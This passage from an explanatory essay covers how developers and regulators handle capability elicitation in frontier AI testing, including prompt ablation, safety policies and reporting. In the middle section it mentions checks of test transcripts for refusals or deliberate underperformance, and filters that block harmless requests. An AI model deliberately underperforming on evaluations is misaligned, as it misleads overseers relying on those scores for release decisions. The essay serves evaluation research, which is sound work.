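Changing the standard from spending 1% of compute to matching likely adversaries brought it closer to what a release decision needs, but made compliance harder to check. Anyone with access to a developer's accounts can check whether it met the spending rule, although the developer can meet that rule with poor methods and never let the model reason before answering. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has matched likely adversaries unless it reports what it tried.

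In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and relies more on published arguments about risk. In version 3.4, still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk. It also calls for outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, but requires their review only in some circumstances.

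Recent tests include other precautions against underestimating a model. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran automated biology tests on several snapshots saved during training and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score for each test. This is cautious because the highest of several scores tends to be a little too high.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals or deliberate underperformance. If a problem affects 0.3% of transcripts, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the checking model must still detect it.

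Taking the highest score across snapshots and checking transcripts for refusal or deliberate underperformance do not replace a prompt ablation. If every snapshot gets the same weak prompt, even the highest score may be far too low. The transcript check can miss this because a model that tries hard and fails shows no sign of refusing or underperforming on purpose.

### What other developers and governments ask for

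Company policies tend to promise good elicitation without saying how much is enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation" as a feature these policies share and describes it as an intention to avoid underestimating what a model can do. A developer could sincerely intend this and still test the model with only one prompt.

Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, dealt with the margin through the timing of its evaluations. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. These "early warning evaluations" were meant to leave a safety buffer before a model reached a dangerous level of capability.

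OpenAI's cautious biology scores and helpful-only tests for GPT-6 Astra account for refusals, and its fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b accounted for the effects of further training. But a model that reasons poorly under a particular prompt could still score below its actual ability on tests that use only that prompt.

The European Union's code of practice is more demanding because it requires state-of-the-art elicitation, a standard that rises as methods improve. Chain-of-thought prompting was new in 2022, but by 2024 Anthropic called it basic, so a reasoning test that left it out would be hard to defend under such a rule.

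METR (2025) offers developers an example safety framework, and an earlier version of it followed a draft of the code. The framework's standards for evaluations cover the team's qualifications and resources as well as the tests themselves. That makes sense, because requiring the best methods achieves little if the evaluators have only a few days.

A key requirement of California's SB 53, according to Anthropic, is that developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak method but does not by itself make the method stronger. Draft US guidance from NIST advises evaluators to choose the objective before designing the test. This matters for release decisions because a company that reuses scores from its product benchmarks may have measured ordinary use when it needed to know what someone misusing the model could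 achieve.

### Objections to relying on the strongest prompt

Most users will never find the strongest prompt, so a decision based on it may overestimate what they can do. If 1% of people asking GPT-4V about photographs used the final prompt (77.6% accuracy) and the rest asked the plain question (20.6%), average accuracy would be about 21%.

People can copy prompts, which weakens this objection. Once one person finds a prompt that works, everyone else can paste it. If half of those asking used the stronger prompt, the average would rise to 49%. The average is also the wrong figure when a single success could do great damage. The score from a plain question is still worth reporting because it shows what people could do without any effort and how useful the model is in ordinary work.

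Overestimating a model has drawbacks too. Anthropic set a wide safety margin for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, and says in its September 2026 system card that the filters will continue to block some harmless requests. A developer that adds a generous allowance to every score will restrict more legitimate users, so it should base the allowance on retested failures where it can.

Another valid objection is that test accuracy is not the same as harm. A stalker using a model with 77.6% accuracy still has to work out which answers are right, and every photograph in the test contained facts that the researchers could infer. Anthropic's manipulation test has a similar weakness because its targets are simulated. This is a good reason not to treat a limit such as 60% as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

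The uncertain link between the test and real harm does not justify using a weaker prompt. That uncertainty exists with any prompt, and a weak one adds a second error by understating how well the model can do on the test. A low score is still useful evidence if someone misusing the model would need the tested skill. For example, METR considered it unlikely that an agent with a time horizon below one hour would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even though METR's test tasks did not involve causing one.

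Scores matter less when the developer will apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but it applied the corresponding protections regardless. A different prompt might have changed the scores, but it would have changed the decision only if Anthropic had been relying on a low score to justify leaving those protections out.

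Cost is a weaker objection to testing several prompts on short questions than on agent tasks. Running GPT-4V on all the photograph questions cost about $12, so ten prompts would cost about $120. An agent test with 100 tasks, five prompts and three attempts per task requires 1,500 attempts, which would cost about $15,000 at AISI's average of about $10 for an attempt with a large token limit. Staff time may be a bigger constraint than money, because people have to write the prompts and read the failures. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, so time pressure was still a problem after Anthropic lengthened its testing interval.

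Evaluators can save money by running a full ablation only when it could change the decision. Suppose the limit is 60% and earlier work on similar models suggests that better elicitation would add at most 25 points. A model that scores 20% with a reasonable first prompt probably doesn't need the ablation, and one that scores 70% on new questions has already crossed the limit. The ablation is worth running for a model that scores 45%. Anthropic similarly skips trials with human participants for models such as Sonnet 5 that are less capable than ones it has already assessed. This approach works only if the 25-point estimate is based on evidence, since a developer that guesses too low will skip the tests that would have revealed the mistake.

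### What to report

Readers of a release decision need enough detail to judge whether another prompt could have reversed it. Published evaluations often omit even basic statistics. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also point out that a system card is good evidence of the procedure a developer says it followed, but not independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

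The table below shows what a developer could report for the invented model. The mean, best and worst scores show how much the prompt matters, while the held-out result removes the luck in picking the best prompt. The refusal and extraction figures show whether the worst prompt failed for reasons unrelated to skill. Refusals could account for the whole gap between the worst and best prompts in this example. The effort entry matters most to readers with a different threat model, because it lets them see which methods the developer never tried. If the text of a prompt could help misusers, the developer can describe it in general terms and show the full version to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

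| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A person who can only send prompts and has a few hundred dollars |
| Model tested | Exact version and date, hosted by the developer, normal safeguards on |
| Prompts tried | 12: direct answer, chain of thought and few-shot, with four wordings of each |
| Thinking budget | Highest effort level, 6,200 reasoning tokens on average, 0.4% of replies cut off |
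| Refusal rate | 3% with the best prompt, 41% with the worst |
| Unparsed answers | 1% with the best prompt, 6% with the worst |
| Scores on 1,000 development questions | Mean 39%, best 51%, worst 22% |
| Held-out result | 48% on 2,000 new questions, 95% interval 45.8% to 50.2% |
| Effort spent | Six working days and $900 of model use |
| Retested failures | 24 of 200 solved with an image tool and a vote over ten attempts |
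| Not tried | Fine-tuning, web search |
| Adjusted score and limit | 56% for a hosted release, against a limit of 60% set before testing |
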